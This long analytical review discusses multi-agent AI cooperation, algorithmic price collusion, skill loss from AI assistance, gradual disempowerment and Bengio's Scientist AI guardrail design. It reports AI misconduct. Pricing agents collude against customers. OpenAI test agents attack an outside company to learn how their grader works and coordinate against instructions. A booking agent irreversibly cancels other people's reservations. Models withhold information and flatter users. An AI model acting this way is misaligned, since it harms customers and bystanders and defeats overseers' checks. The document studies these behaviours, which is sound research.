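One of the paper's main real examples is pricing software. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) let Q-learning algorithms repeatedly set prices in a simulated market with a few sellers. Q-learning estimates from experience how rewarding each action is in each situation. Without communicating, the algorithms learned to charge more than the competitive price. If one cut its price, the others punished it with lower prices for a while, then gradually returned to high prices.

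The collusion example is a strange one for a paper about AI trained alone, because the algorithms learned together and cooperated very well with each other at customers' expense. Trivedi and his co-authors can fairly call that a bad equilibrium, but it came from training systems among other learners. In *Robust Algorithmic Collusion* (2022), collusion vanished when the algorithms were used outside their training environment, so the gap between training and use protected customers.

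Some evidence of collusion comes from real markets. *Mitigating Retaliatory Algorithmic Collusion in Repeated Games* (2026) cites a study of German petrol stations by Assad and colleagues, in which profit margins rose in two-station markets after both stations adopted algorithmic pricing. However, the survey *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025) finds little evidence that companies widely use Q-learning, the method in most of the experiments. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) describes a test by Fish and colleagues of whether language models would collude without being told to. According to Trivedi and colleagues, the models set prices above the competitive level. Such collusion may be fragile. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) shows that it is harder to sustain when agents differ in patience, because an agent that cares less about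 future profits has more reason to undercut the rest. In the booking game, this would be an agent with a $\gamma$ below 0.31.

The other prominent example is the Flash Crash of May 6, 2010, when American share prices collapsed and mostly recovered within about 35 minutes. Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues quote the official account in *The Flash Crash*. A mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 stock-index futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. The program was set to sell at 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, "without regard to price or time", and sold about 35,000 contracts in 13 minutes. The traders who normally buy such contracts and quickly resell them never held more than 6,000 in total. During the turmoil, investors made more than 20,000 trades in individual securities at prices that differed by at least 60 per cent from those a few minutes earlier.

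The program sold as if the market would go on absorbing contracts, which resembles the mistake the paper describes. But it followed a fixed, untrained rule, so it had no training score to fall short of. The other traders don't fit the paper's account well either. Kirilenko and colleagues found that the fastest ones kept to their usual pattern as prices fell, while slower market makers changed theirs. The end of the crash better supports the paper's views on institutions, because the exchange's software paused trading for five seconds and prices steadied when trading resumed.

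The paper's appendix gives a more fitting example. Early search engines ranked web pages partly by the links pointing to them, which were a good sign of quality while people added links for their own reasons. Once links brought visitors, spammers began to manufacture them, and each change to the rankings has since led to new tricks. Search engines stayed useful because their operators kept updating them. Developers may likewise keep the gap tolerable by regularly retraining a model.

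### Training for a world that responds

Trivedi and colleagues want developers to plan for these reactions from the outset, starting with testing. A static test of the booking agent replays last year's records, whereas a "dynamic" test would put it in a simulated city where rival agents and restaurants learn from what it does, and would score the arrangement they end up in. The designers would have to decide how the other actors learn, how far each one models the others, and which kind of equilibrium to score. They would also need scores that can be compared across systems. Trivedi and colleagues acknowledge that no existing method does all of this. The simulation would also be useful only if its restaurants responded as real ones would.

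The paper also proposes making institutions, such as rules, reputation systems and sanctions, part of the design. In the booking example, restaurants could agree to charge $10 for every table released on the day. An agent that held three tables and released two would then pay $20. To a user who values the dinner at $100, the extra 9 or 10 percentage points are worth only $9 or $10, so agents would go back to holding one table. *Institutional AI* (2026) tests a similar approach in a simulated market, with public rules meant to stop language-model agents from colluding. *Mitigating Retaliatory Algorithmic Collusion in Repeated Games* instead adds a penalty to the agent's learning rule so that threats can no longer keep prices high.

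Governments already make rules of this kind, so skeptics ask why AI research has to change. Trivedi and colleagues answer that a capable system can find gaps in rules faster than regulators can close them. They also point out that the threat of lawsuits was not enough to make cars safer, and that seatbelts and crumple zones were needed. This is a good argument for designing safer systems, but the skeptics have some support because the booking fee works on agents trained alone.

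Others would prefer a single well-aligned system to many interacting ones, which can race, collude or deadlock. The paper accepts that interacting systems can fail in these ways, but argues that a single system would still have to deal with people, institutions and other software.

The last part of the proposal treats human agency as a structural feature of the system. Developers would measure the system's effect on people's skills and choices in every evaluation, because a test of what a person and an AI produce together today misses slow changes such as skill loss and gradual disempowerment. People would also keep the power to contest decisions, which the paper considers necessary for those decisions to be legitimate. These are good reasons to keep people involved, but they do little to solve the booking problem, because most diners would probably say yes if asked whether their agent should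 hold three tables.

### Prediction and self-play

Trivedi and colleagues give several reasons to doubt that even a very capable system could work out in advance how everyone will respond. A widely used new AI creates situations that have no precedent in its data, people react to forecasts about themselves, and the possible combinations of responses soon become too many to handle. An agent also has to model rivals that are modeling it, which leads to a regress. If it stops at some point, it is treating them as fixed again.

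*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) shows that the regress is not a barrier in principle. It extends AIXI, Hutter's theory of an ideal agent, to agents that predict their own actions along with everything else, and finds that these agents can form consistent predictions of one another. But no computer could run such an agent exactly, so the practical difficulty remains.

A booking agent wouldn't need perfect foresight to cooperate. If it could predict only that rivals would copy it within a week, and it gave weight to later Fridays, it would have reason not to hold three tables, because it would lose more than it gained. But if the agents never met again, even perfect foresight would not help, because an agent that correctly predicted everyone else would hold three tables would still do better by holding three. Greater capability can therefore help sustain a good custom, but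 it doesn't remove the incentive to break it in a single encounter. The paper adds that people in an open society could reject decisions imposed on them even if the predictions behind those decisions were right. This point concerns what people should accept, and does not make an uncooperative system more likely.

Another objection is that self-play, in which a program trains against copies of itself, already provides opponents that adapt. DeepMind's AlphaZero, for example, reached a superhuman level at chess and Go this way. In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues at Google (2026) trained small neural networks on 100-round prisoner's dilemmas. Networks that trained only against another learner ended up defecting, while those that played half their games against a learner and half against randomly chosen fixed strategies learned to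 cooperate.

Those networks had to infer an opponent's type from its moves, and when the researchers told them the type, they went back to defecting. Weis and colleagues explain that an agent which adapts during a game is open to extortion, because an opponent can push it into cooperating on bad terms. When two such agents push each other, both become more cooperative. The experiment supports what Trivedi and his co-authors say about self-play, since an adaptive opponent was not enough to produce cooperation. It gives less support to their call for a new research paradigm, because standard training methods did produce cooperation once the opponents were varied enough, at least in one simple game.

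### How likely is "unlikely"?

The paper argues that cooperation is unlikely but does not estimate how unlikely. The abstract in the conference's listing, *Position*, is worded differently and says that a solipsistic superintelligence "cannot guarantee" cooperation. This claim is much weaker and would be true of almost any system. The paper also responds to people who want to wait for more evidence, arguing that the technology may be too entrenched to change by the time the harm is undeniable.

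If the paper is right that more capable systems exploit others more aggressively, better models should cooperate less. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) provides some evidence of this. In public goods games, where players decide how much to pay into a shared fund, models trained to reason contributed less than traditional ones.

Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, tested 25 models on 38 games and found more mixed results. In the prisoner's dilemma, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 71.5 per cent of the time and OpenAI's GPT-5 Nano 1.5 per cent. People cooperate in about 37 per cent of one-shot games. A model's developer explained more of the variation than its size or reasoning ability. Cooperation fell across generations of OpenAI's small models and rose across Google's, from 8.3 to 56.8 per cent. Models released since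 then may differ. But all 25 came from broadly the kind of training that the paper making this argument criticizes, so such training does not by itself make a model uncooperative.

The averages don't show how the models differed in the last round. Google's Gemini 3 Pro often cooperated for nine rounds and then always defected in the tenth, when nobody could punish it. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 57 per cent of the time in the last round. Trivedi and colleagues warn that cooperative behavior in training may not last once the situation changes, and Gemini's last-round defection is a small example.

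Models can also fail to help when they lose nothing by helping. Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026), in *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, put ten copies of a model in a group, gave each copy information the others needed, and told them all to maximize the group's revenue. OpenAI's o3 reached 17 per cent of the best possible result, while the weaker o3-mini reached 50. o3's result rose to 95 per cent when software answered every request for information, but was 15 per cent when software made the requests and o3 had to answer them. This shows that o3 could do the work but did not share what it knew. Across eight models, capability and performance were almost unrelated, though eight is too few to rule out a moderate link. A small bonus for sharing improved the results of models that had withheld information. This again suggests that the right rule can make up for a lack of cooperative training.

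### An experiment that would decide

Researchers could settle much of this by training copies of the same model in four ways, with equal computing power. One copy would learn from records of past behavior. A second would use the same records but also train to forecast how others will react to it. A third would train by self-play, and the fourth among a varied population of learning agents under changing rules. The researchers would then test each copy in unfamiliar markets, negotiations and shared-resource problems, with opponents that adapt, including human volunteers in some runs. They would measure each copy's train-test-deploy gap and the results for everyone affected, including customers, because a price cartel would otherwise look like a success. Repeating the experiment with progressively larger models would show the effect of capability.

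Trivedi and his co-authors would be right if larger copies trained on records showed a wider gap and did more harm to others, but larger copies trained among the varied population did not. If the forecasting copies closed the gap as they grew, the problem would be a lack of capability, as the paper's opponents believe. If the self-play copies succeeded, it would mean that developers already have the method they need. If every copy did badly until the researchers added something like the booking fee, and did well afterwards, developers could keep training systems alone and leave cooperation to whoever writes the rules.

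## Loss of human agency: evidence from how people use AI

Trivedi and his co-authors want every evaluation of an AI system to check for skill loss and gradual disempowerment. By the end of 2026, researchers had looked for such effects in programmers, doctors and ordinary chatbot users. The objection that AI reduces human agency combines three losses that can happen separately. A translator who lets a machine do all the translating may lose a skill but still make her own decisions. A man who asks a chatbot whether to leave his wife, and obeys, has given up control over a decision without losing any skill. Citizens could keep their skills and make their own choices but lose collective influence because employers and governments no longer need to listen to them.

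### Learning with an assistant

The evidence is strongest for AI's effect on skill, because researchers can randomly assign who gets AI help. According to Anthropic's summary of *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026), 52 mostly junior engineers each had to build two features with Trio, a Python library they had never used. Some had an AI assistant that could write the correct code on request. They finished about two minutes sooner than those who coded by hand, a difference that could be due to chance. In a quiz a few minutes later, the AI group averaged 50 per cent and the hand-coding group 67 per cent. The gap was widest on debugging questions, which test the skill needed to catch an AI's mistakes.

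Quiz scores seem to have depended heavily on how people used the assistant. The twelve who relied on it to write or fix their code averaged about 33 per cent. Another twelve, who asked it for explanations or asked conceptual questions, averaged about 69 per cent, slightly more than those who coded by hand. But the engineers chose how to use the assistant, and curious engineers may both ask more questions and learn more even without AI. Only two people followed the best-scoring pattern, which was to generate code and then ask about it.

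Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, ran three larger experiments with 1,222 people in total. In the first, participants worked through twelve fraction problems, and some participants had GPT-5 in a sidebar. The researchers then removed the assistant without warning, and everyone did three more problems alone. Those who had used AI solved 57 per cent of them, and the others solved 74 per cent. The true gap is probably smaller, because the researchers had excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the first twelve problems, and a weak participant with AI could pass that filter by copying answers.

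In the second experiment, the researchers tested everybody before introducing the AI, and the gap shrank. People given AI later solved 71 per cent of the problems on their own, against 77 per cent for the group without it. They also skipped more problems, 10 per cent against 7, but this too could be chance. Most participants with AI said they had used it mainly to get answers, and they later solved 65 per cent of the problems. Those who had asked for hints solved 76 per cent, and those who had ignored the AI solved 89 per cent. The last figure is a reason for caution about the other two, because people who ignored the AI did the same work as the group without it and should also have scored about 77 per cent. They were probably abler or keener from the start, which a three-question pretest missed.

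Later studies of programming students suggest the same. Bergh and Vassar (2026), in *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT*, gave 55 students either ChatGPT or an ordinary web search. The ChatGPT group wrote better code (89 per cent against 69) but recalled less about it, both immediately afterwards (41 per cent against 53) and two days later (39 against 52). Since the gap hardly changed over the two days, these students seem to have taken in less rather than forgotten faster. However, an earlier study of beginners learning Python found no significant effect on retention.

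In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) had 54 students build a web version of a game like tic-tac-toe with AI. Some used an agent that edited their code, and the others used a chatbot that offered only short, generic snippets. The agent's users did better on the task but much worse on questions about their own code. When both groups then had to extend the game without the agent, its former users did only slightly better, and that advantage came from starting with better code. Since both groups had AI, the harm in this experiment came from handing over the writing of the code. Students preferred the agent even though they reported understanding less.

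All these experiments lasted between a few minutes and two days. They can show that AI caused a difference, but not whether the difference lasts for years or whether people adjust. Longer studies can track changes over years, but have trouble showing that AI caused them. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a site for programming practice and contests, from 2018 to 2025. Skill grew more slowly among users whose practice looked more AI-assisted, but not among those who had reached the teams for elite contests. The study suggests that contests that ban AI select people who practice with its help and exclude those who let it practice for them. But users chose how to practice, so those who were already learning more slowly may have turned to AI more.

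*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) points out that AI companies' usage data cover millions of people but mostly capture skills they already have, while experiments can observe learning but only in small groups. According to the paper, current evidence does not prove that AI is eroding learning at scale. The studies discussed here support that caution, but they make it likely that a beginner who asks for finished answers learns less in that session.

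### Colonoscopy with and without AI

Experts can also lose a skill they already have. In a colonoscopy, a doctor inspects the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, and software can mark suspicious spots on the screen. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* found only one study with direct evidence of what happens to clinicians when they work without such help. In that study, Budzyń and colleagues (2025) examined 1,443 colonoscopies that 19 experienced doctors in Poland performed without the software in the three months before and the three months after their clinics introduced it. The share in which the doctors found an adenoma fell from 28.4 to 22.4 per cent.

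A fall of a fifth would matter to patients, but a before-and-after comparison cannot separate the software's effect from that of other changes. The doctors may have seen different patients in the second period. If they tended to save the software for patients who seemed likely to have adenomas, the remaining patients would have had fewer of them, and the rate would have dropped even if no doctor had lost skill.

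In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI software, while they used it and after it was removed. The table gives the percentage of colonoscopies in which they found a polyp at least 5 millimeters across.

| Doctors | Before | With AI | After |
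|---|---|---|---|
| 7 less experienced | 31.9 | 39.5 | 36.3 |
| 6 experienced | 28.3 | 26.7 | 27.2 |

The software helped the less experienced doctors while they had it. Once the researchers adjusted for differences between patients, neither group was significantly better or worse afterward than at the start.

This trial is the closest thing to a retest of the Polish result, but it measured something slightly different. Budzyń and colleagues measured doctors' unaided work during a period when they also used AI, while Pedersen and colleagues measured it after the AI had been removed. Pedersen and colleagues point out that a skill could fade while AI is in use and come back later. The software also made no measurable difference to the experienced Norwegians' performance, so they may not have relied on it enough to lose any skill. The trial included so few doctors that it could have missed a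 moderate loss, since its margin of error for the experienced group includes a fall from 28.3 to about 23 per cent.

Other research makes a large, lasting loss less likely. Pedersen and colleagues cite a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues in which unaided detection held steady after AI was introduced, although three years of extra practice could have hidden some decline. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, found that trainees taught with the software later did better on their own, but the study included only six people. A hospital could get a clearer answer by switching the software off on randomly chosen days and comparing its doctors' performance on those days with that of colleagues who had never used it.

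### Handing skills to tools

Many people would reply that losing some skills is nothing to fear, because people have always handed skills to tools and gained freedom by doing so. Few sailors can now navigate by the stars, but satellite navigation takes them to more places more safely. *Protecting and Promoting Human Agency in Education* (Viberg, Cukurova and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to teaching. If AI writes the comments on students' essays, a teacher can spend the time helping students act on them. The teacher may gain more control over the work this way than by checking every comment.

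The reply works well for navigation because even a driver who cannot read a map can easily tell whether the tool got her to the right place. But a programmer who cannot debug may not know that an agent's code is faulty until it fails in use. In colonoscopy, the skill that might fade is the one doctors need to notice what the software missed. In such work, a person can safely give up the skill only if the tool is reliable without supervision, or if enough other people keep the skill and check the tool's work.

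Whether people gain any freedom also depends on who controls the time they save. A teacher who saves five hours a week could spend them with students, but the school could instead assign her another class.

Earlier tools also left people with the harder part of the job. A calculator does the arithmetic, but somebody has to know which sum to do. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues observe in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that AI can increasingly do both parts. If so, someone who hands over one skill can no longer count on moving up to a more demanding one.

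### Decisions and beliefs in 1.5 million conversations

Even skilled people lose agency if they let a machine decide what they believe or want. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) examined this loss in 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude. Sharma and McCain worked for Anthropic at the time. The researchers call a conversation disempowering if it leads people to form false beliefs, make value judgments that are not really their own, or act against their values.

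They illustrate this with a person deciding whether to support a building project that would clear a forest. A chatbot could convince this person that the forest is only scrubland. It could pressure someone who cares about nature into putting economic needs first. Or it could draft a public comment that the person sends without noticing that it misstates their view. Losing a skill counts as disempowerment only if the person needed that skill to see the facts, judge them or act accordingly, so a sailor who loses navigation skills by relying on satellites isn't disempowered in this sense.

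It is rarely possible to tell a person's values from a transcript, so the researchers mostly measured "disempowerment potential", meaning signs that a conversation could have one of these effects. Claude models rated conversations from one week in December 2025. Severe potential for false beliefs, the most common severe kind, appeared in 0.076 per cent of them, or about one in 1,300. At 100 million conversations a day, that would be 76,000 a day. Typically, the chatbot agreed too readily, for instance by confirming a user's belief that colleagues and government agencies were spying on them.

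The rates depend heavily on the subject. About 8 per cent of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of some kind. Software conversations made up about 40 per cent of the total, and less than 1 per cent of them had such potential. Some users had the chatbot write all their romantic messages and tell them how many hours to wait before sending each one. Signs that a user had acted on such help against their own values appeared in 0.018 per cent of all conversations. Several of these users regretted messages they had sent and said things like "it wasn't me".

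These numbers could be too low, because people who regret a message may never return to tell the chatbot, and the study looked at each conversation in isolation. They could also be too high, because researchers cannot tell from a log whether harm followed. When a chatbot called someone's partner abusive, for example, it may have been right. The check on the ratings was also lenient. Over 95 per cent of the ratings fell within one level of a human's, but the scale had only four levels, from none to severe, so a program that always answered "mild" would also have come within one level in every case except the severe ones.

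Sharma and colleagues also studied more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down between late 2024 and late 2025. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment became more common over the year, especially after May. The researchers could not tell whether the model, the users or the kind of user who leaves ratings had changed. Users rated these conversations higher than average, even when they had apparently come to believe something false. They gave lower ratings only when there were signs that they had acted against their values, often with regret. Users can't mark down a harm they haven't noticed, so a company that trained its models on these ratings alone would risk rewarding that harm. The researchers also tested a model that Anthropic uses to score answers during training, and found that its scores did not strongly favor or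 penalize disempowering replies.

### Collaboration and dependence

Anthropic also publishes an Economic Index, which sorts the tasks people bring to Claude into those AI does for them and those it does with them. *AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans* reports that the 2026 edition classed 52 per cent of tasks as augmenting the user, up from 47 per cent in 2025. This is some evidence against the idea that people hand over more work to AI as models improve.

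It is weak evidence about agency, though. A percentage can rise while the total amount of delegated work also grows. The Index also covers one company's users. A long agent run that replaces a week of somebody's work may count no more than a short chat about a recipe. And the classification describes the form of an exchange, not who is in charge. Someone who trades fifty messages with a chatbot about what to text a girlfriend looks like a collaborator, but may be sending whatever the chatbot suggests.

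Designing AI as a partner therefore does not by itself answer the objection. Sharma and colleagues describe conversations with strong signs of reliance. One group of users consulted Claude before almost everything they did, asking questions such as "should I shower or eat first". Others treated it as a therapist or a romantic partner, gave it a name and an anniversary, and were distressed when a conversation reached its length limit. These systems were patient, attentive and always available, as people want a partner to be. The users may have been in trouble before they started chatting, and a chatbot may be better than nothing for someone with no other support. But this evidence does not suggest that a friendlier design would make them less dependent.

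Liu and colleagues argue that a good mentor knows when not to help, and that AI should likewise aim to improve what its user can do later. For example, a tutor could give a hint first and the answer only after the student has tried the problem. They cite a study by Bastani and colleagues in which high school students who had practiced mathematics with GPT-4 did worse without it, while a version built as a tutor partly prevented the harm. Such tools face a commercial problem, because the students in Balepur's experiment preferred the tool that taught them less. Good results from a team of people and AI are also weak evidence about human agency, because the team can improve while its human members get worse.

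### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit and colleagues are concerned with the third loss, of collective influence. In their account of AI catastrophe, people end up with no say even if every AI does exactly what its owner asks. Most other accounts involve a system that seizes power or a person who misuses one. Two of the six researchers, Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud, also worked on the study of Claude conversations.

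The argument starts from the claim that economies, cultures and governments mostly give people what they want, though often imperfectly, and that nothing guarantees this. People influence these systems partly on purpose, by voting, striking and choosing what to buy. The systems also have to serve people because they cannot run without workers, taxpayers, soldiers and audiences. Kulveit and colleagues think this dependence may do more than deliberate control to keep the systems serving people, and that people overlook it because every society has had it.

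If AI takes over the work, both kinds of influence weaken, because machines can fill strikers' jobs and people without wages have less to spend. Suppose a government gets 80 per cent of its revenue from taxes on working people. A general strike would soon leave it short of money. If AI companies came to pay most of the taxes and working people only 20 per cent, the same strike would cost the government a quarter as much. Kulveit and colleagues point to countries that live on oil revenue, whose governments tend to be less responsive to their citizens. But even those governments need police and soldiers, who can refuse orders. Governments could eventually automate much of that work too.

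AI would also act on existing bad incentives, such as the profit in addictive entertainment, more effectively than people do. The losses would spread from one system to another, because companies that grow rich on AI can use the money to influence laws and public opinion in favor of more AI. Attempts to fix this can make things worse. If a government taxed AI profits and paid everyone an income, for example, people would depend on a government that no longer needed them. Eventually, people might live comfortably but be unable to change anything, or they might be unable to afford land, energy and food because AI systems put these resources to more profitable use.

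The main criticism of this account is that it underestimates how much people would resist. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, calls it technologically deterministic, meaning that it assumes technology develops by its own logic and society merely adapts. Kulveit and colleagues describe many feedback loops, but according to Jedlička all of them make the problem worse. Real societies also produce opposition, such as protest movements, new laws and refusal. Jedlička expects fear of advanced AI to cause major conflict, possibly before the technology arrives, so history could branch or reverse instead of moving in one direction.

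This is a good objection to treating a slow decline as the default, but it goes a little too far. Kulveit and colleagues do consider whether people would notice and stop the process. They answer that competition would remove the firms and countries that held back, and they propose several countermeasures. But they don't explain when resistance succeeds, as it sometimes has. Jedlička's alternative isn't very reassuring either, since a violent conflict over AI could be worse than a slow decline. If Kulveit and colleagues are right about where people's influence comes from, protest will work best while employers and governments still need workers, and a public that waits until the harm is obvious may have little bargaining power left.

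So far the argument relies more on reasoning and historical comparison than on measurement. Kulveit and colleagues say labor has received around 60 per cent of US income for over a century, a steadier share than Siddarth and colleagues describe. On either account workers still receive most of the income, so by this measure the process has barely started. Kulveit and colleagues suggest also tracking AI's share of the economy, the proportion of major corporate decisions that AI mostly makes, and how much money it spends without supervision. Increases in these would show that institutions need people less. Researchers would also have to show that such institutions then treat people worse, for example that governments listen less to voters once they rely on AI companies for revenue.

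Sharma and colleagues add that people will probably have to compete with human-AI teams before they compete with AI alone. If those teams win on speed and cost, but their human members mostly approve what the AI drafts, the work could drift away from what people value even while those members all still have jobs.

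## Scientist AI: a predictor without goals

In the worst conversations that Sharma and colleagues studied, the chatbot typically agreed too readily with its user. Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award-winning computer scientist, blames such flattery on training that rewards an AI for pleasing people. He thinks the same training could also lead AI systems to deceive people or resist shutdown. In June 2025 he launched LawZero, a nonprofit in Montreal, to build an alternative called Scientist AI, which would have no goals of its own and would estimate how likely a statement is to be true. Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* would allow this kind of capable but passive system.

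### How training can produce unwanted goals

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, argue that companies can give an AI agent goals that nobody chose. A language model first learns to continue text that people wrote. People write to persuade, mislead and protect themselves, so a model that imitates them may pick up the same drives. Developers then reward the model for answers that people like or for completing tasks. If they reward the wrong thing, the agent may exploit the mistake, as a taxpayer exploits a loophole. Even with the right reward, the agent may learn a goal that fits the training examples but leads to unintended behaviour in use. Almost any goal also gives a capable agent a reason to stay switched on and gain resources, because both help it achieve that goal.

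Lu and Bengio (2026), in *AI Safety*, cite the OpenAI agents that got out of their test environment. Each agent's task was to exploit a software flaw and retrieve a secret code. The agents found a way to calculate the codes without exploiting anything, but expected an automated grader to reject codes obtained that way. About 700 agents took part in an attack on the company Hugging Face, mainly to find out how the grader worked. The grader did not check how they had obtained the codes. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, although they were supposed to work separately. One justified going beyond its instructions with the words "Peers doing it. We should continue."

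Lu and Bengio also describe an Australian who asked an agent whether it could move him up from fourth place on the waiting list for a gym class. The agent discovered that it could cancel other people's reservations and tested this by removing the person at the front. The user asked it to undo the change, but it couldn't.

These cases are good evidence that agents will use means nobody authorized, but weaker evidence of lasting drives such as self-preservation, because the agents' assigned tasks explain most of what they did.

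### Separating claims from facts

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) sets out the design in mathematical detail. Developers would first sort the training data, a step the paper calls epistemic contextualization. Direct measurements, the outputs of computer programs and proven statements count as facts. Almost everything else becomes a record that a particular source made a statement at a particular time. For example, "The product is safe" becomes "Company X stated on this date that the product is safe".

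Suppose a thousand websites copy a company's press release, which says its product is safe. A model that learns to predict the next word will learn that "safe" usually follows "the product is". Scientist AI would have a thousand accurate records of who wrote what, and would have to explain them. One explanation is that the product is safe, and another is that the websites copied the press release. During training, the system must give "the product is safe" its own probability, which must also fit other evidence such as accident reports.

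A component called the Explainer suggests possible explanations, and the predictor estimates how likely each one is. Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues argue in *The Scientist AI* (2026) that the Explainer need not be trustworthy as long as the predictor is. Mathematicians rely on the same principle when they use a program to verify a proof from an unreliable source. The comparison is imperfect because the predictor gives only an estimate, whereas a proof checker gives a definite verdict.

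The 2026 safety paper lists what the sorting must achieve but does not provide a finished method. Borderline cases will be difficult because somebody would have to decide when a scientific conclusion counts as a fact rather than a claim. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* gives "smoking increases the risk of lung cancer" as an example of a factual statement, although that statement is neither a direct measurement nor a proof.

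### Training that ignores consequences

The predictor's target is a Bayesian posterior, the probability that follows from starting assumptions and the data. The starting assumptions, called a prior, give every theory some weight and favor simple ones. Weight then shifts toward the theories that fit the data well. To answer a question, an ideal predictor would average the predictions of all the theories by weight. No real computer can compute this average exactly, but Bengio and colleagues want a training score that is perfect only when the predictor matches it, so that more computing power brings the predictor closer.

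They also require "consequence-invariant" training, meaning that developers never reward the predictor for what its answers cause. Suppose a system publishes the probability that a bank will fail within a month. If it publishes 10 per cent, customers stay calm and the chance of failure is 10 per cent. If it publishes 99 per cent, customers rush to withdraw their money and the chance becomes 99 per cent. Both forecasts are accurate, but the second leaves less uncertainty and would earn a better average score. A system that learned from the results of its published forecasts could therefore learn to cause bank runs.

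Scientist AI would learn only from a fixed set of records. Nobody outside would see its forecasts during training, and developers could not choose between versions by their results in the world. If the bank later failed, developers could add that event to the data for the next predictor. The current predictor could still be used to estimate its own influence, such as how likely the bank is to fail if the predictor publishes a 99 per cent chance of failure. Fornasiere and colleagues acknowledge that getting accurate answers to such hypothetical questions is still an open problem. Where several forecasts would each come true if published, separate code would choose between them by an explicit rule, such as picking the least harmful.

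This is close to what Trivedi and his co-authors call solipsistic training, because the system learns from a record that does not react to it. Bengio and colleagues also assume that the causal mechanisms behind future events already existed in the past. That is more plausible than assuming that future data will look like past data, but the predictor could still be slow to foresee tactics that people invent in response to it. Frequent retraining would help. Commercial pressure is another risk, because a company that kept whichever version its customers liked best would bring back the reward for pleasing people.

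### Two theories and a guardrail

LawZero's first planned use for the predictor is as a guardrail, which estimates the harm an action might cause and blocks the action if the risk is too high. Lu and Bengio give the example of an agent that proposes to install a software patch. With invented numbers, suppose the patch is for a hospital server and the harm to avoid is an outage. According to theory A, the patch is compatible with the hospital's software and the chance of an outage is 1 per cent, the same as without the patch. According to theory B, the patch conflicts with an old program and the chance is 20 per cent. The theories start out equally likely, but the hospital's records fit A three times as well, so A gets a weight of 0.75 and B a weight of 0.25. The predictor's estimate is

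$$0.75 \times 0.01 + 0.25 \times 0.20 = 0.0575$$

or 5.75 per cent. The guardrail in the safety paper compares the odds of harm with and without the action. Here the patch raises them from about 0.010 to 0.061, a factor of six. If the hospital allows at most a doubling, the guardrail blocks the patch. A system that relied only on the likelier theory would have estimated 1 per cent and let it through.

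Staff could then install the patch on a spare server in ten independent trials. If none caused an outage, theory A's weight would rise to 0.96 and the estimate would fall to 1.7 per cent. The odds would be only 1.7 times their usual level, so the guardrail would allow the patch. But the predictor would not arrange the trials itself. Fornasiere and colleagues explain that when two theories fit the data equally well, it averages them and has "no drive to resolve uncertainty through intervention in the world".

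The calculation fails if neither theory includes the real danger, such as a back door hidden in the patch. Blocking the patch is also risky, because hackers may attack the unpatched server. The safety paper assumes that withholding is the cautious choice and leaves other cases for separate analysis, which is a serious gap for software security.

The guardrail can also block the predictor's own answers. In an example from LawZero, a user asks whether certain steps would produce a deadly toxin. The predictor estimates a 55 per cent chance that they would. The guardrail then estimates a 30 per cent chance that releasing this estimate would lead to harm, so the system returns no prediction.

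### The safety theorem

Even with the right training target, developers could end up with a bad predictor on the way there. The safety paper's main theorem limits the chance of this. It calls a predictor dangerous if using it, even behind the guardrail, would raise the risk of some chosen harm above a set limit. The theorem groups predictors into narrow bands by training error, so that each band contains predictors that miss the target by about the same amount. Then

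$$\nu_t(\mathcal{A}) \le C_{\text{bad}} \times R_{\text{shell}}$$

where:

- $\mathcal{A}$ is the set of dangerous predictors;
- $\nu_t(\mathcal{A})$ is the probability that the predictor is dangerous after $t$ steps of training;
- $R_{\text{shell}}$ is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band when developers set up networks at random, before training;
- $C_{\text{bad}}$ is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share within a band.

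If at most one predictor in a billion is dangerous at the start and training multiplies that share by no more than 1,000, the chance of a dangerous result is at most one in a million. If training could multiply the share by a billion, the theorem would guarantee nothing. The proof takes a few lines, and Bengio and colleagues call the result "algebraic" once $C_{\text{bad}}$ is bounded. The safety case therefore depends on two numbers that, as they acknowledge, nobody can calculate directly in practice.

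Their argument that dangerous predictors are rare at the start is that serious harm takes many coordinated errors. They imagine a predictor that acts as the guardrail for a mental-health chatbot. To cause severe harm to 100 healthy users, it might have to approve 100 harmful replies to each of them, or 10,000 in all. If one predictor in 100 makes any given error and the errors are independent, the share that makes all of them is

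$$0.01^{10{,}000} = 10^{-20{,}000}$$

They expect training to leave this share small because nothing in the training signal favors the harmful pattern.

But errors in neural networks are often related. Suppose one predictor in 1,000 has a flaw that makes it underrate harm whenever a message sounds kind. That flaw could produce all 10,000 errors, and the share of dangerous predictors would then be about one in 1,000. Bengio and colleagues say that their number is only illustrative and that the theorem does not assume independence. They also concede in an appendix that dangerous predictors can stop being rare if harmful errors lie in directions that barely affect the training error. A bias toward kind-sounding messages might be such a case.

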